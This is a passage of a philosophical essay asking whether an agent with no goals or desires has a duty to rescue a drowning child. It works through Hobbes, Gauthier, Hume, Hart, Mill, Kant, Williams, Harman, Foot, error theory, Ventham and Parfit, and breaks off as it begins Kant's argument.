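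One of Hobbes's laws of nature that doesn't concern covenants requires people to accommodate themselves to others. Hobbes condemns those who insist on keeping things they don't need and others do, and compares them to an irregular stone that builders throw away because it takes up too much room. This law is about as near as he comes to a duty of easy rescue, and an agent that left a child to drown would surely break it. But his argument for the law is that those who break it cause war and deserve to be cast out of society. That gives people who want peace a reason to follow it, but an agent without goals does not want peace.

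Hobbes distinguished a just man from a frightened one. He held that a man who refrains from injustice out of fear is still unrighteous, because the benefit he sees in refraining shapes his will. A just man is too proud to owe his comfort to fraud or a broken promise, and Hobbes thought such people rare. The agent at the pond fits neither description, since it has neither fear nor pride.

### Power that nobody can resist

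In a later chapter of *Leviathan*, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, Hobbes considers someone who doesn't need an agreement. He thinks everyone naturally starts with a right to everything, including to rule everyone else. People give up this right because they can't enforce it and are in danger while they try. If one man had been irresistibly powerful, he would have had no reason to give it up and could have ruled the rest as he chose. God has such power, and Hobbes derives God's right to rule from it rather than from his having created us. For the same reason, God could justly make Job suffer, although Job had done nothing to deserve it.

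Hobbes adds that God has no ends, so our worship serves no purpose of his. This makes God look rather like an agent without goals. Irresistible power is different from a lack of goals, since a tyrant whom nobody could resist might still want many things, and an agent that wanted nothing might be too weak to lift the child. But other people have nothing to offer either of them or threaten them with. If people take on duties only in exchange for safety, neither the tyrant nor the agent would ever take any on.

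The agent would be no more bound as God's subject than as his equal. Hobbes says that God rules, properly speaking, only over those who believe in his commands and in the rewards and punishments attached to them. Stones and animals are not his subjects, because they do not understand commands. Nor are atheists, because they do not recognise his word, hope for his rewards or fear his threats, and Hobbes classes them as enemies. The agent at the pond might understand every commandment and believe that God had issued it, yet feel neither hope nor fear. Hobbes doesn't discuss this case, but it is hard to see how he could call the agent a subject.

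That would explain why nobody could govern the agent, but it would not show that the agent could do no wrong. If the tyrant with the palaces tortures a prisoner, he is too strong for anyone to stop, but we don't usually conclude that the prisoner has no grounds for complaint. Hobbes can resist this only by insisting that every wrong breaches an earlier agreement, and the prisoner's case is a good reason to doubt that.

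### Gauthier's bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to answer the Foole without relying on a sovereign. He starts from the fact that when each person directly pursues her own advantage, everyone may end up worse off than necessary. Hume had given the example of two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Both would do better if they helped each other harvest, but the farmer whose corn ripens first will have no selfish reason to return the favour. The second farmer foresees this, so neither helps and both lose part of their crop.

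Moore explains in *Gauthier's Contractarian Morality* that Gauthier wants to derive moral rules from the rational choices of self-interested people who take no interest in each other's welfare. Self-interest is an uncontroversial motive, so if he can show that moral rules serve it, he can easily explain why people should obey them.

Gauthier's solution is to become a *constrained maximiser*, someone who keeps fair agreements with people she expects to keep them too, even when she could gain by cheating. A *straightforward maximiser* cheats whenever it pays. Gauthier assumes that people can judge each other's characters imperfectly, but better than by guessing, so a constrained maximiser will often find honest partners and avoid cheats.

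Suppose that when two people meet, there are four possible results for each of them. Let *D* be the value of cheating a partner who cooperates, *C* the value of cooperating, *N* the value of having no agreement, and *S* the value of cooperating with a cheat. Let *r* be the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that one of them fails to recognise a cheat who has recognised her. It is then better to be a constrained maximiser when

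*rp*(*C* − *N*) > *rq*(*D* − *N*) + (1 − *r*)*q*(*N* − *S*).

The left side is what she gains by cooperating with people like herself. The first term on the right is what she would have gained by cheating them, and the second is what she loses when cheats deceive her.

In Gauthier's example, *D* is 1, *C* is 2/3, *N* is 1/3 and *S* is 0. Half the population are constrained maximisers, who cooperate with each other two times out of three, and a cheat deceives them one time in five. The left side comes to 1/9, or about 0.111, and the right side to 1/15 + 1/30, or 0.1. A constrained maximiser can therefore expect about 0.411 from each meeting and a cheat 0.4. If cheats deceived her one time in four, the right side would rise to 0.125 and a cheat would do better.

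*Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen, 2009) reports Gauthier's conclusion that it is rational "under certain conditions" to be disposed to cooperate fairly. Even under those conditions, a farmer who has had help with her corn would do better by staying at home than by keeping her side of the bargain. Gauthier thinks that if it was rational for her to acquire the disposition, it is rational for her to act on it. Derek Parfit objected that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. For example, a person might be safer if a blackmailer knew that threats would make that person act irrationally.

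Whoever is right about the farmer, the argument fails for the agent at the pond. For a goal-free agent, cheating (*D*), cooperating (*C*), going without an agreement (*N*) and falling for a cheat (*S*) are all worth the same, so every bracket in the condition is zero. Both sides are then zero whatever the values of *r*, *p* and *q*, and the condition is not met because it requires one side to be greater than the other. The agent therefore gains nothing by being either a constrained maximiser or a cheat.

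An agent without goals could not make the bargain. Gauthier divides the benefits of cooperation by comparing how much each side gives up as a fraction of what it stood to gain. The agent stands to gain nothing and gives nothing up, so its fraction is 0/0, which is undefined. The villagers might be glad to have it as a lifeguard, since it would never ask for wages, but they couldn't strike a deal with it because they have no wages it would want.

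Gauthier also limits what people may do to one another before they bargain. Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints?*, explains that this proviso, adapted from John Locke, forbids worsening someone else's situation except to avoid worsening one's own. It does not forbid failing to improve someone's situation. To judge whether one has made a person worse off, Gauthier compares their situation with how they would have fared in one's absence. If the agent had not been at the pond, the child would have drowned, so leaving her in the water does not make her worse off, but pushing her in would. Gauthier thinks that people have reason to respect the proviso because they hope to cooperate with others on good terms, and the agent has no such hope. So the proviso prohibits drowning the child, but Gauthier has not given the agent a reason to observe it. John Rawls's contract, whose parties don't know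 what positions they will occupy, may escape this difficulty.

### Hume's powerless creatures

If justice is a bargain, people who have nothing to bargain with are in danger. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines a species of rational creatures living among us, too weak in body and mind to resist us or retaliate, however badly we provoked them. He thinks the rules of justice would not restrain our treatment of them, and that they could not own property, so they would have to give us their food if we wanted it.

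Hume still holds that we would be "bound, by the laws of humanity, to give gentle usage to these creatures". He thinks this is our situation with animals, and that people are too ready to put other people in the same position. He writes that what he saw as Europeans' superiority over the Indians tempted them to imagine that the Indians were in this position, and to throw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity".

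To a goal-free agent, everyone is like Hume's imagined creatures, who are too weak to make us feel the effects of their resentment. Nobody can hurt the agent, even by suing it or burning down its house, so a heavyweight boxer has no more power over it than the child in the pond. If justice is possible only between parties that can hurt each other, the agent owes justice to nobody. It might still owe everybody what Hume calls "gentle usage", which could well include pulling a child out of the water.

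Whether the agent has a duty to treat the weak gently depends on what binds us to do so. Hume says that our compassion and kindness are the only check on our power over them. If the laws of humanity are simply these feelings at work, they do not restrain an agent that has neither. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), however, he describes a person who lacks some good motive that most people have, hates himself for it, and acts from a sense of duty as the motive would have led him to act. Hume also says that we blame a father who neglects his child, even though the father evidently lacks the affection that would have made him look after her. So Hume does not think that lacking a kind feeling frees someone from a duty. But he relies on normal human feelings to say what the duty is, and the man who acts from duty at least has enough feeling to hate himself.

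Another part of Hume's discussion makes it less clear that the agent is exempt from justice. He argues that property rules arise because they are useful to the public. If nature gave everyone everything they wanted, nobody would bother to call anything "mine". A village of goal-free agents would also have no use for property rules, because none of them would want anything that another had. But the agent at the pond lives among people who do want things, and rules that kept it from trampling their crops would be useful to them even if the agent gained nothing.

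The powerless creatures would also find rules against taking their food very useful. Hume can call such rules "totally useless" only because he counts the convenience of the strong and not that of the creatures, and he gives no good reason for doing so. If we count everyone a rule would protect, including those who can't retaliate, the rule may apply to the agent too, but it is then no longer justified as a bargain.

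### The gunman

So far, the problem has been that the agent can't feel a penalty or a benefit. But H. L. A. Hart, a British philosopher of law, argued that penalties don't create duties even for people who can feel them. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he describes a gunman who orders someone to hand over his money and threatens to shoot him if he refuses. If the victim complies, we would say that he was *obliged* to hand over the money, but not that he *had an obligation* to.

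For Hart, "he was obliged to pay" is mainly a statement about the victim's psychology. The victim believed that something unpleasant would happen if he kept the money, and he handed it over to avoid that. The threat has to be fairly serious, so a threat to pinch him would not be enough, and he must be able to reasonably expect the gunman to carry it out. None of this gives him a duty, and a man can have a duty without any of it. If the law requires him to report for military service, he has an obligation to report even if he is sure that nobody will find out if he doesn't and that he has nothing to fear.

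The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin tried to avoid psychology by defining an obligation by how likely a person is to suffer for disobeying. Hart points out that we can say without contradiction that a man had an obligation to report for service but had no chance of suffering for disobeying because he had bribed the police. Hart's more basic objection is that breaking a rule justifies punishment as well as making it likely, and a definition based on likelihood leaves out the justification.

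Arthur Goodhart, Hart's predecessor as professor at Oxford, reached a similar view in *English Law and the Moral Law*. He argued that judges apply a sanction because they recognise that a rule is obligatory, and that the sanction doesn't make it so. Otherwise there would be no difference between a law and an arbitrary command. For example, if one driver pays £60 to park for a month and another pays a £60 fine for blocking the fire exit, both lose the same amount of money, but only the second has broken a rule.

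Hart keeps some role for sanctions. He holds that people think of a rule as imposing an obligation when they insist on it and put serious pressure on anyone who breaks it. For moral rules, the pressure may be only disapproval or an appeal to shame and guilt. But a person can have an obligation without feeling this pressure. Hart mentions a hardened swindler who had an obligation to pay his rent but felt no pressure to pay when he made off without doing so.

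The agent at the pond is in the swindler's position. If its neighbours insist that people rescue drowning children, and put pressure on anyone who doesn't, the rule applies to the agent whether or not it minds what they think. The agent then has an obligation in the same sense that Foot's club member is subject to the smoking-room rule. This doesn't give it a reason to obey, and Hart wasn't trying to show that it did. His account also depends on most people minding the pressure. He says there might be little point in talking about a person's legal obligations if sanctions did not generally follow offences. In a village where nobody had goals, nobody would have any use for disapproval.

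### Mill's connection between wrongness and punishment

Even if fear does not create duties, duty and punishment may still be necessarily connected. John Stuart Mill, in *On the Connexion Between Justice and Utility* (1861), the last chapter of *Utilitarianism*, says that we don't call an act wrong unless we mean that the person ought to be punished for it, whether by the law, by other people's opinion or by their own conscience. This is how Mill distinguishes wrong acts from those that are merely unhelpful or unwise. We might wish a neighbour would give away more of his money and think less of him for being stingy, but if we don't think anyone could rightly make him give it, we don't think he has a duty to.

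Mill would probably have counted rescue in the pond case as a duty. In *On Liberty* (1859), he includes saving a fellow creature's life among the things society may rightly hold a person responsible for not doing. But none of his three punishments would hurt an agent without goals. It does not mind prison or contempt, and if it has a conscience, it can only judge that it has done wrong, without feeling any pain. So on Mill's view, it seems the agent cannot do wrong, because nobody can punish it.

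This follows only if "ought to be punished" means that punishing the agent would work. Mill does not define duty that way, though a utilitarian might be expected to, since punishment is painful and needs to be justified by its results. He compares a duty to a debt, which others may exact from a person, and says there may be good reasons not to exact it, because doing so would be imprudent or would harm other people. In that case the person still had the duty, and would have had no right to complain if someone had enforced it.

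Suppose that a man borrows £500 from his sister and then loses everything he owns. She can't get her money back, even by going to court, but he still owes it to her. The agent at the pond could be in a similar position. It would have nothing for a punishment to take away, but it could still be liable to punishment, and would have no grounds for complaint if the villagers condemned it for letting the child drown.

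The comparison is imperfect because the brother may find a job next year, and we know exactly what it would be for him to pay. If nothing could ever be bad for the agent, it is not clear that anything could count as punishing it, and it would be strange to say that someone ought to punish it if nobody could. Mill's best answer is to rely on blame. The villagers can tell the agent that it did wrong, and mean it, even though the blame doesn't hurt it. Whether it makes sense to blame or punish such an agent is a question about responsibility, but Mill needs only that the agent be what he calls a proper object of punishment.

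This rescues Mill's account of what it means to call something wrong, but it doesn't explain why the agent has the duty. The obvious reason the villagers may condemn the agent is that it left a child to die when it could easily have saved her. They would be arguing in a circle if they then said that it ought to have saved her *because* they may condemn it. Mill avoided this mistake because he thought that duties ultimately rest on the general happiness. He used punishment to explain which of the many ways of promoting happiness we regard as duties.

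### Kant on laws that depend on an interest

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant gives a general argument against attempts like those of Hobbes and, much later, Gauthier. He says earlier philosophers saw that duty binds people to laws, but thought those laws came from outside the person's own will. People would then need some interest to attract or force them to obey. Kant concludes that these philosophers never arrive at a duty, but only at what someone with a certain interest must do, so the command is always conditional.

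A shopkeeper in the same book charges everyone the same price, including a child who would not notice being overcharged. He may do this only because a reputation for honesty is good for business. If so, "Don't overcharge children" is sound advice to him only while he needs the reputation. The advice no longer applies on the day he sells the shop and leaves town, but most people think it would still be wrong to overcharge the last child who came in.

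A follower of Hobbes could reply that people never lose some interests. They can sell their shops, but everyone wants to stay alive, so rules that help us stay alive apply to everyone. Kant anticipated something like this. He agreed that all human beings want to be happy, but he still classed advice about how to be happy as hypothetical because it depends on that wish. The distinction might never make a practical difference for human beings. It does at the pond, where the agent has no wish to be happy or to stay alive, so rules that depend on such a wish don't apply to it.

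The argument assumes that moral duties are unconditional, which not everyone accepts. Foot argued in 1972 that morality might consist of hypothetical imperatives, and that people who care about others can follow it on those terms. Someone who agrees with her can accept everything Kant says about laws that depend on an interest and add that moral laws are among them. Kant himself thought the moral law must come from the agent's own rational will, and that it would then bind the agent without depending on any interest.

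Kant adds that it makes no difference whether the interest is one's own or someone else's. If this means that a duty can't depend on whether the agent cares about a drowning child, then it rules out sympathy as a ground, along with greed and fear. But the child needs help whether or not anyone cares about her. Kant has shown at most that the agent's duty can't depend on its taking an interest in her need, and the need itself might still ground the duty.

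## Decide whether a duty needs a desire to rest on

According to claim (2), every reason depends on one of the agent's goals, so the goalless agent at the pond has no reason to wade in. Anyone who accepts this has to say either that the agent has no duty or that it has a duty but no reason to comply.

### Hume on reason and passion

The case for (2) usually starts with Hume's *Treatise*. Hume thought we use reason only to work out how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, and to discover what causes what. Neither kind of discovery moves anyone who doesn't already want something. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and if he wanted nothing, the total wouldn't move him to do anything.

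Hume also argued that a passion cannot be contrary to reason. A belief can be false because it represents the world, but anger no more represents the world than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. So a passion is unreasonable only when it comes with a mistaken belief, as when a walker fears a harmless snake because he thinks it's an adder. Hume concluded that it isn't contrary to reason for a man to prefer the end of the world to a scratch on his finger.

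If the agent at the pond leaves the child in the water, Hume could call it inhuman but not unreasonable, because it need not be making any mistake.

This doesn't yet establish (2). Hume's argument about the merchant concerns what moves people, while (2) concerns what counts in favour of acting, and the example of the woman asleep in the burning house showed that these can differ. His argument about passions may also prove too much. He wrote that actions can deserve praise or blame but cannot be reasonable or unreasonable. On that view, a thirsty man has no more reason to drink than the agent has to rescue the child. Anyone defending (2) has to explain how desires give us reasons and why nothing else can.

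### Williams and the empty set

The British philosopher Bernard Williams tried to do this in *Internal and external reasons* (1981). His example is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. If they mean that joining would serve something he already cares about, they are saying he has an *internal* reason, and they should withdraw the claim if they learn that it wouldn't. If they would stand by the claim no matter what he cared about, they are saying he has an *external* reason. Williams suspects that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else.

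Williams calls everything in a person that can motivate them their *subjective motivational set*, or *S*. It includes desires, loyalties, projects, patterns of emotion and ways of judging things good or bad. These need not be selfish, so a man's *S* might contain a love of gin and devotion to his sister's children.

A desire in *S* gives him no reason to act if it depends on a false belief. Suppose he wants a gin and tonic, but the bottle he takes for gin contains petrol. He thinks he has a reason to mix what is in the bottle with tonic and drink it, but he doesn't. He may also have a reason he doesn't know about, such as a reason to open the cupboard where his wife has put the gin.

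People can discover their reasons by deliberating, and for Williams this involves much more than finding means to an end. The man might look for the most convenient way to get what he wants, fit two plans into one afternoon, or work out what would make for an entertaining evening. He might imagine tomorrow's hangover so clearly that he no longer wants the gin, or imagine something new and begin to want it. Williams's condition is roughly this:

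*A* has a reason to do *X* only if sound deliberation could lead *A* from the contents of *S* to doing *X*.

The condition applies even to a person's own needs. Williams accepts that someone has no internal reason to take medicine he needs if he really doesn't want to be well, is not mistaken about anything, and could not reach that desire by deliberating. But when someone says he has no interest in the medicine, we may suspect that deep down he does want to be well.

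The agent at the pond has no goals. If it also has no loyalties or patterns of emotion, its *S* is empty and it has nothing to deliberate from. It then has no internal reason to wade in, however badly the child needs help. It also has no internal reason to stay dry or to step out of the way of a falling tree.

Williams still has to show that there are no external reasons. His argument goes roughly as follows:

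1. If something is a reason for a person to act, the person could act on it, and it would then help to explain the action.
2. Only something that motivates the person can explain an intentional action. An external reason is supposed to exist whether or not it motivates anyone, so it can't explain an action by itself. But the person's belief in it might.
3. If Owen came to believe that family honour was a reason to enlist, this would motivate him. But then he would have a suitable motive in his *S*, and we could say he had an internal reason. So if external reasons are different, the difference must lie in how he came to believe in them.
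4. Owen's family might win him over with a stirring speech, but that isn't enough for a defender of external reasons, who thinks that Owen should change his mind because he is considering the matter correctly. The claim must therefore be that rational deliberation would motivate him to enlist whatever he had cared about before.
5. Deliberation has to start from existing motives. If it could lead Owen from his existing motives to enlisting, he had an internal reason all along. If it couldn't, the claim in step 4 is false.

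A defender of external reasons could reply that every rational agent is disposed to do whatever it believes it has reason to do. The agent at the pond may have such a disposition, since its judgment that it ought to save the child can move it. Williams answers that the disposition has no effect until the agent believes it has a reason to save the child, and we still don't know what would make that belief true. He seems right. A soldier's disposition to obey any order he believes his captain has given doesn't show that the captain has given one.

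Step 5 is weaker. John McDowell, in *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995), argued that someone can come to see a reason without deliberating their way to it, perhaps through upbringing or something like a conversion. Suppose a boy from the city sees a bird on a fence and notices only that it is small and brown. After a year with a birdwatcher, he can see that it is a merlin. He didn't deduce this from his earlier beliefs, but the bird was a merlin all along. The agent at the pond might likewise come to see that the child's danger is a reason to help her.

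Williams admits that there is no sharp boundary between rational thought and conversion, and he thinks a good theory should allow for this. But if conversion counts as sound deliberation, an agent with an empty *S* might reach a reason. If it doesn't count, we need to know why a reason must be something the agent could reach by deliberating from its present motives. Defining internal reasons as relative to *S* doesn't explain why. Philosophers disagree about what his argument is, and *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* suggests that most have misread it.

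Even if Williams is right, we also need claim (1) to conclude that the agent has no duty. He deliberately leaves "ought" out of his argument. He is also willing to call people cruel, selfish or inconsiderate, and objects only when a critic implies that they must be irrational as well.

### Harman's visitors

Gilbert Harman links duties to reasons. In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), he imagines intelligent beings from outer space who land on Earth and care nothing for human life or happiness. The fact that an action would hurt us gives them no reason to avoid it. Harman thinks it would be odd to say that they ought not to hurt us, or that it would be wrong of them to attack. We would fight them and consider them terrible enemies, but we would not accuse them of neglecting a duty.

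Harman says the same of a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, whose upbringing taught him to respect the "family" and despise everyone else. His next job is to kill a bank manager called Ortcutt, and he would laugh if we told him that he ought not to. Harman thinks we can call the man a criminal and send the police after him, but that we would misuse language if we said he ought not to kill Ortcutt.

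Harman distinguishes what someone ought to do from what ought to be the case. He accepts that murderers ought not to be killing people, if this means only that the killing is terrible. In the same sense, the child ought not to be drowning. But this assesses the situation without giving the agent a duty to change it.

He explains the oddness with his theory of morality. An act can be wrong relative to one implicit agreement between people but not another, just as a dog can be big for a chihuahua but not for a dog. When we say someone ought to do something, we imply that they have a reason to do it and that we approve of that reason. He assumes such reasons come from the person's goals, desires or intentions. The visitors have no suitable goals, so we can't make that kind of judgment about them.

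Harman admits that he is only assuming that Kant was wrong to think reason could motivate people by itself. His visitors therefore show what someone who accepts (1) and (2) should say, but they give us little reason to accept (2). His best independent evidence is that it sounds too weak to say it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews. He doesn't think the enormity of the crime explains this, because it sounds less odd to say that Stalin ought not to have gone ahead with his killings if we imagine that he dreaded them but believed the alternative was even worse. But a remark can sound too weak and still be true, such as telling someone dying of thirst in the Sahara that the place is rather dry.

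Harman later used a similar case in class, as he describes in *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*. He asked students to suppose that invulnerable Martians had no reason at all to refrain from harming us, and then asked if it would be wrong of them to do so. He describes three possible conversations. In the first, a student says it would not be wrong. In the second, a student says it would, but withdraws this when Harman points out that the Martians have no reason to refrain. In the third, a student says she thought he meant no reason of self-interest, and doesn't see how the Martians could lack a moral reason, so she is rejecting (2). No student says both that the Martians would be doing wrong and that they have no reason to refrain.

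The agent at the pond is a harder case for Harman than the visitors. He says we make these judgments only about those we suppose moral considerations can motivate. The visitors fail this test, but the agent may pass it, because it can form the goal of saving the child when it concludes that it ought to. Yet it has no earlier goal that could be the source of a reason. Human beings usually meet both conditions or neither, so Harman didn't have to choose between them.

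### Foot's villain

Foot thought in 1972 that a person could have a duty without having a reason to fulfil it. In her example, a club member breaks the smoking-room rule even if he has no reason to obey it, and she held that people who reject morality can violate their duties in the same way. Such a man "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". He need not be irrational, because she thought people act irrationally when they defeat their own purposes. The agent at the pond has no purposes to defeat, so nothing it did could be irrational in this sense.

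Foot suggested that people who feel that morality binds us more tightly than this may be mistaking a feeling for a thought. A man who says he had to stay in bed with a cold means that he would have suffered for getting up, and a nurse who says she has to make her rounds is taking her job for granted. But people say that we have to be moral even if we wouldn't suffer for being immoral and have no project that requires morality, and Foot doubted that this meant anything. We learn moral rules through strict teaching and come to feel that we can't escape them, much as someone can feel that he is falling when he isn't.

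Foot agreed that people who say the agent ought to care about the child are using the moral "ought" correctly. But she denied that the fact that someone ought to care is in itself a reason to start caring. On her view, then, the agent ought to rescue the child and ought to care about her, but has no reason to do either.

Foot did not think this endangered morality. She pointed out that during the siege of Leningrad only the citizens' loyalty to their city kept the Germans out, and nobody there seems to have worried that loyalty might not be enough. People can likewise fight for justice as volunteers. This is a good answer to people who fear that humans will stop being decent without believing in categorical imperatives, but it doesn't help the child, because the agent will not volunteer.

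Foot later gave up this view. Alex Voorhoeve, who interviewed her, writes that whether it is rational to be moral troubled her throughout her career. Before that, she had thought she needed to show that virtue benefits the virtuous person, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) notes that she changed her mind about whether moral judgments necessarily give people reasons. She also gave up the comparison with etiquette, according to a 2021 article for teachers by Women in Parenthesis. But she may have been wrong to abandon the view, and it remains the clearest version of the claim that the agent has a duty and no reason to comply.

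### If nobody has duties

J. L. Mackie, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), and Richard Joyce, in *The Myth of Morality* (2001), agreed with Foot that moral rules don't automatically give people reasons, but thought this was fatal to morality. Joyce illustrates the point with a reluctant gladiator, Celadus, whose case Ventham (2023) discusses in *Morality without Categoricity*. The rules forbid Celadus to throw sand in his opponent's eyes. A Roman spectator will still say he ought not to throw it, even after learning that he wants to and that it would save him. This "ought" is *weakly categorical*, like the rules of Foot's club. A *strongly categorical* requirement would also give him a reason to comply, whatever he wanted.

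According to Joyce, when people say that murder is wrong, they mean that a strongly categorical requirement forbids it, and they would not count anything less as morality. If all reasons depend on desires, no requirement is strongly categorical, so nobody has any moral duties, just as no woman was ever a witch if being a witch requires magical powers. This view is called *error theory*.

Mackie added that moral values would be very strange, because merely knowing about one would have to show us what to do and make us want to do it, and nothing else we know of works like that. On this view, knowing about the child's danger would have to move even the agent at the pond. A defender of (3) doesn't need to claim that much, and can say that the danger is a reason for the agent to act without saying that the agent is certain to respond to it.

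If error theory is true, nobody has moral duties, whether or not they have goals. A passer-by who loves children has a reason to save the child, because she wants the child to live, but she has no duty to, and neither do the child's parents. Someone who turns to error theory because they doubt that an agent without goals has duties must therefore accept that nobody else has any.

The argument depends on both (2) and the claim that morality must be strongly categorical. If we are more confident that parents ought to feed their children than we are of either premise, it is reasonable to give up one of the premises rather than the duty. Foot gave up the claim that morality must be strongly categorical, and so does Ventham.

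### Duties only for those who care

Ventham accepts (2) but thinks most people have real moral duties. Her example is Bren, who wants to help others and therefore ought to go to a protest for a good cause. It is raining, and Bren has a cat asleep on her lap. She would rather stay home, but she still wants to help, which is why she feels torn. Ventham uses this to explain how morality can have authority over us even if it depends on our desires. Finding a duty inconvenient doesn't free us from it, because we still have the desire it depends on.

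She also denies that her view makes morality a matter of taste. On her view, what counts as morally good is the same for everyone, but only people with moral desires have moral duties. She compares this with the law of a country, which exists independently of what people want but doesn't apply to everyone. The comparison is imperfect because French law applies to British tourists based on where they are, not what they want. They must drive on the right in France even if they have no interest in French law.

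The agent at the pond has no moral desires, so Ventham would say it has no duty to save the child. She thinks this fits what we believe about babies and animals. A small boy who stops drawing on the walls only to stay out of trouble is not yet acting on a moral reason. When his parents tell him he ought not to draw there, they are training him. He starts to have moral duties when he begins to care about doing right or about the harm he does.

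But the boy also starts to understand morality at about this age, so we can't tell from his case which change matters. A baby neither cares about other people nor understands what it would be to wrong them. To find out whether lacking the desire is enough to exempt someone, we need an agent that fully understands morality but doesn't care. The agent at the pond is like this, and so is the rare human being with no moral desires. Ventham accepts that such people have no moral duties, but their cases are the ones in dispute.

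Ventham also has to explain how we can condemn them. She imagines Marlene, who could easily join the protest but would rather reorganise her bookshelf. Even if Marlene has no reason to go, we can call her selfish and say she falls short of moral standards. Ventham points out that we can criticise things that have no reasons, such as a noisy bird, a boring painting or a storm that damages the trees in the park.

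Benjamin Kiesewetter, whom Ventham quotes, thinks it is incoherent to criticise people for something while accepting that they had sufficient reason to do it. Ventham's examples answer him if criticism means saying something negative, but we don't usually accuse a storm of wronging anybody. When the villagers condemn the agent for leaving the child in the water, they mean that it should have pulled her out. On Ventham's view, they can say this only in the sense in which Celadus should not throw sand.

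This brings her close to Foot. Both think the agent falls short of a moral standard and has no reason to meet it. Foot is willing to say that the standard binds the agent, while Ventham says the agent has no obligation unless it has a reason. They disagree partly about how to use the word "obligation".

| View | Does the agent at the pond have a duty? | Does it have a reason? | Does a passer-by who cares about the child have a duty? |
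|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | Left open | No | Left open |
| Harman | We can't properly say so | No | Yes, if she shares our moral agreement |
| Foot in 1972 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mackie and Joyce | No | No | No, though she has a reason |
| Ventham | No | No | Yes |

### A desire that morality serves

Someone who accepts (2) might hope to show that every agent has at least one desire that morality serves, so that everyone has some reason to be moral. Tilley accepts that desires give people reasons, but replies that a desire need not give us a reason for every act that would satisfy it.

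Suppose Alf wants to drive home and can take either of two equally good routes. He can't take Route 1 without intentionally not taking Route 2, so any reason to take Route 1 would be a reason not to take Route 2. But his desire to get home is no reason not to take Route 2, which would get him there just as well. So the desire gives him a reason to take one of the two routes, but no reason to take Route 1 in particular.

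We can apply this to a man at the pond whose only desire is to cool his feet. He could do that by wading out to the child or by standing in the shallows, so his desire gives him a reason to do one or the other, but no reason to wade out in particular. Wading out would cool his feet more than sitting on the bank would. Tilley says this would give him a reason to wade out if those were his only options, but he can also stand in the shallows.

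If morality is only as good as its alternatives at getting someone what he wants, his desires don't give him a reason to choose it. An agent without goals has no desires that could give it a reason either.

### Parfit's agony argument

Derek Parfit attacked (2) directly in *On What Matters* (2011). He imagined someone who knows that a future event will cause him a period of agony. This person has thought about it as clearly and fully as possible, but he still doesn't want to avoid it, and he has no other desire that the agony would frustrate. If reasons depend on present desires, even those that survive ideal deliberation, he has no reason to avoid the agony. But Parfit thought it obvious that we all have a reason to avoid future agony, so he concluded that desire-based theories of reasons are false.

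A similar character appears in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The man cares about his future pains in the normal way, except when they will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than mild pain on Wednesday. He knows the agony will hurt just as much on a Tuesday and that he will hate it when it comes. He is not making a factual mistake, so Hume would find nothing contrary to reason in his preference. Most of us would think he has an excellent reason to choose the mild pain on Wednesday.

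One reply is that agony partly consists of wanting it to stop, so nobody could be in agony without a desire. That is plausible, but the man won't have this desire until Tuesday, and he has to choose the day now. A defender of (2) could count his future desires too, but Williams can't easily do this, because the man's present *S* may offer no route to caring about Tuesday. And if the man can have a reason to serve a desire he doesn't have yet, we need to know why he couldn't have a reason to serve someone else's present desire.

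The other reply is to accept that he has no reason to avoid the agony. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* points out that arguments from intuitions about cases don't convince anyone who doesn't share the intuitions. But Schroeder's example of Ronnie and Bradley, who disagree about dancing, also appeals to our intuitions. The dancing example makes it plausible that some reasons depend on desires, and the agony example that others don't. We can believe both unless someone has an argument that all reasons must be alike, and Williams's argument was too weak to show that.

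If even one reason can exist without a desire, we can't infer that the agent at the pond has no reasons from its lack of desires. But Parfit's argument does not show that the agent has a reason to save the child. Someone could think that our own future agony gives us a reason regardless of what we want, but that other people's danger does not. The agent may also be incapable of agony, in which case Parfit's example doesn't directly apply to it.

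### The cost of letting indifference cancel duty

Suppose a man who cares a little about other people sees a child drowning in a pond. He feels a twinge of concern but leaves to catch his bus. Ventham can say that he broke a duty. Over the next ten years he stops caring about anyone, and then he leaves another child to drown in the same pond. On Ventham's view he had no duty this time, which means that becoming a worse person freed him from the duty.

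He might even do this on purpose, by taking a pill every morning that removes the last of his concern before he walks past the pond. A defender of (2) can answer that he has a duty not to take the pill, because he still cares about people when he swallows it. This may be true, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with leaving the child afterwards. It also doesn't apply to the agent at the pond, which never cared about anyone and so had no concern to remove.

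A better answer is that the pill makes him unable to help. If it had paralysed his legs, we would blame him for taking it, but we wouldn't say he had a duty to wade in while paralysed. Indifference, though, only makes a rescue unlikely. A man who doesn't care about a child can still walk into the water, and so can the goal-free agent, if its judgment that it ought to save her can move it.

Foot's 1972 view avoids this problem, since the man still has a duty after he takes the pill. But she has to say that he then has no reason to fulfil it. Suppose someone on the far side of the pond shouts to the agent, "She's drowning!" On Foot's view, the agent learns that a rule applies to it but is given no reason to go in. Most people who shouted this would think they had given the agent a reason.

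## Try to derive the duty from rational agency

The agent at the pond wants nothing, but it can reason about what to do and act on its conclusion. Kant thought that this ability alone gives an agent duties. Some recent philosophers agree that certain requirements follow from what it is to be an agent, a view known as *constitutivism*. If they are right, claim (2) is false, because an agent can have a reason that depends on none of its goals.

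### From an empty will to a universal law

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, begins with what he thinks we all believe about duty. The command not to lie holds for every rational being, not just for human beings. If lying were wrong only because people need to trust each other, a rational being that needed nobody could lie as much as it liked. So Kant looks for a ground that doesn't depend on human needs or feelings. His argument goes roughly like this:

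1. A duty holds for every rational being, whatever it wants.
2. So when an agent acts from duty, what guides its will can't be some result that it wants.
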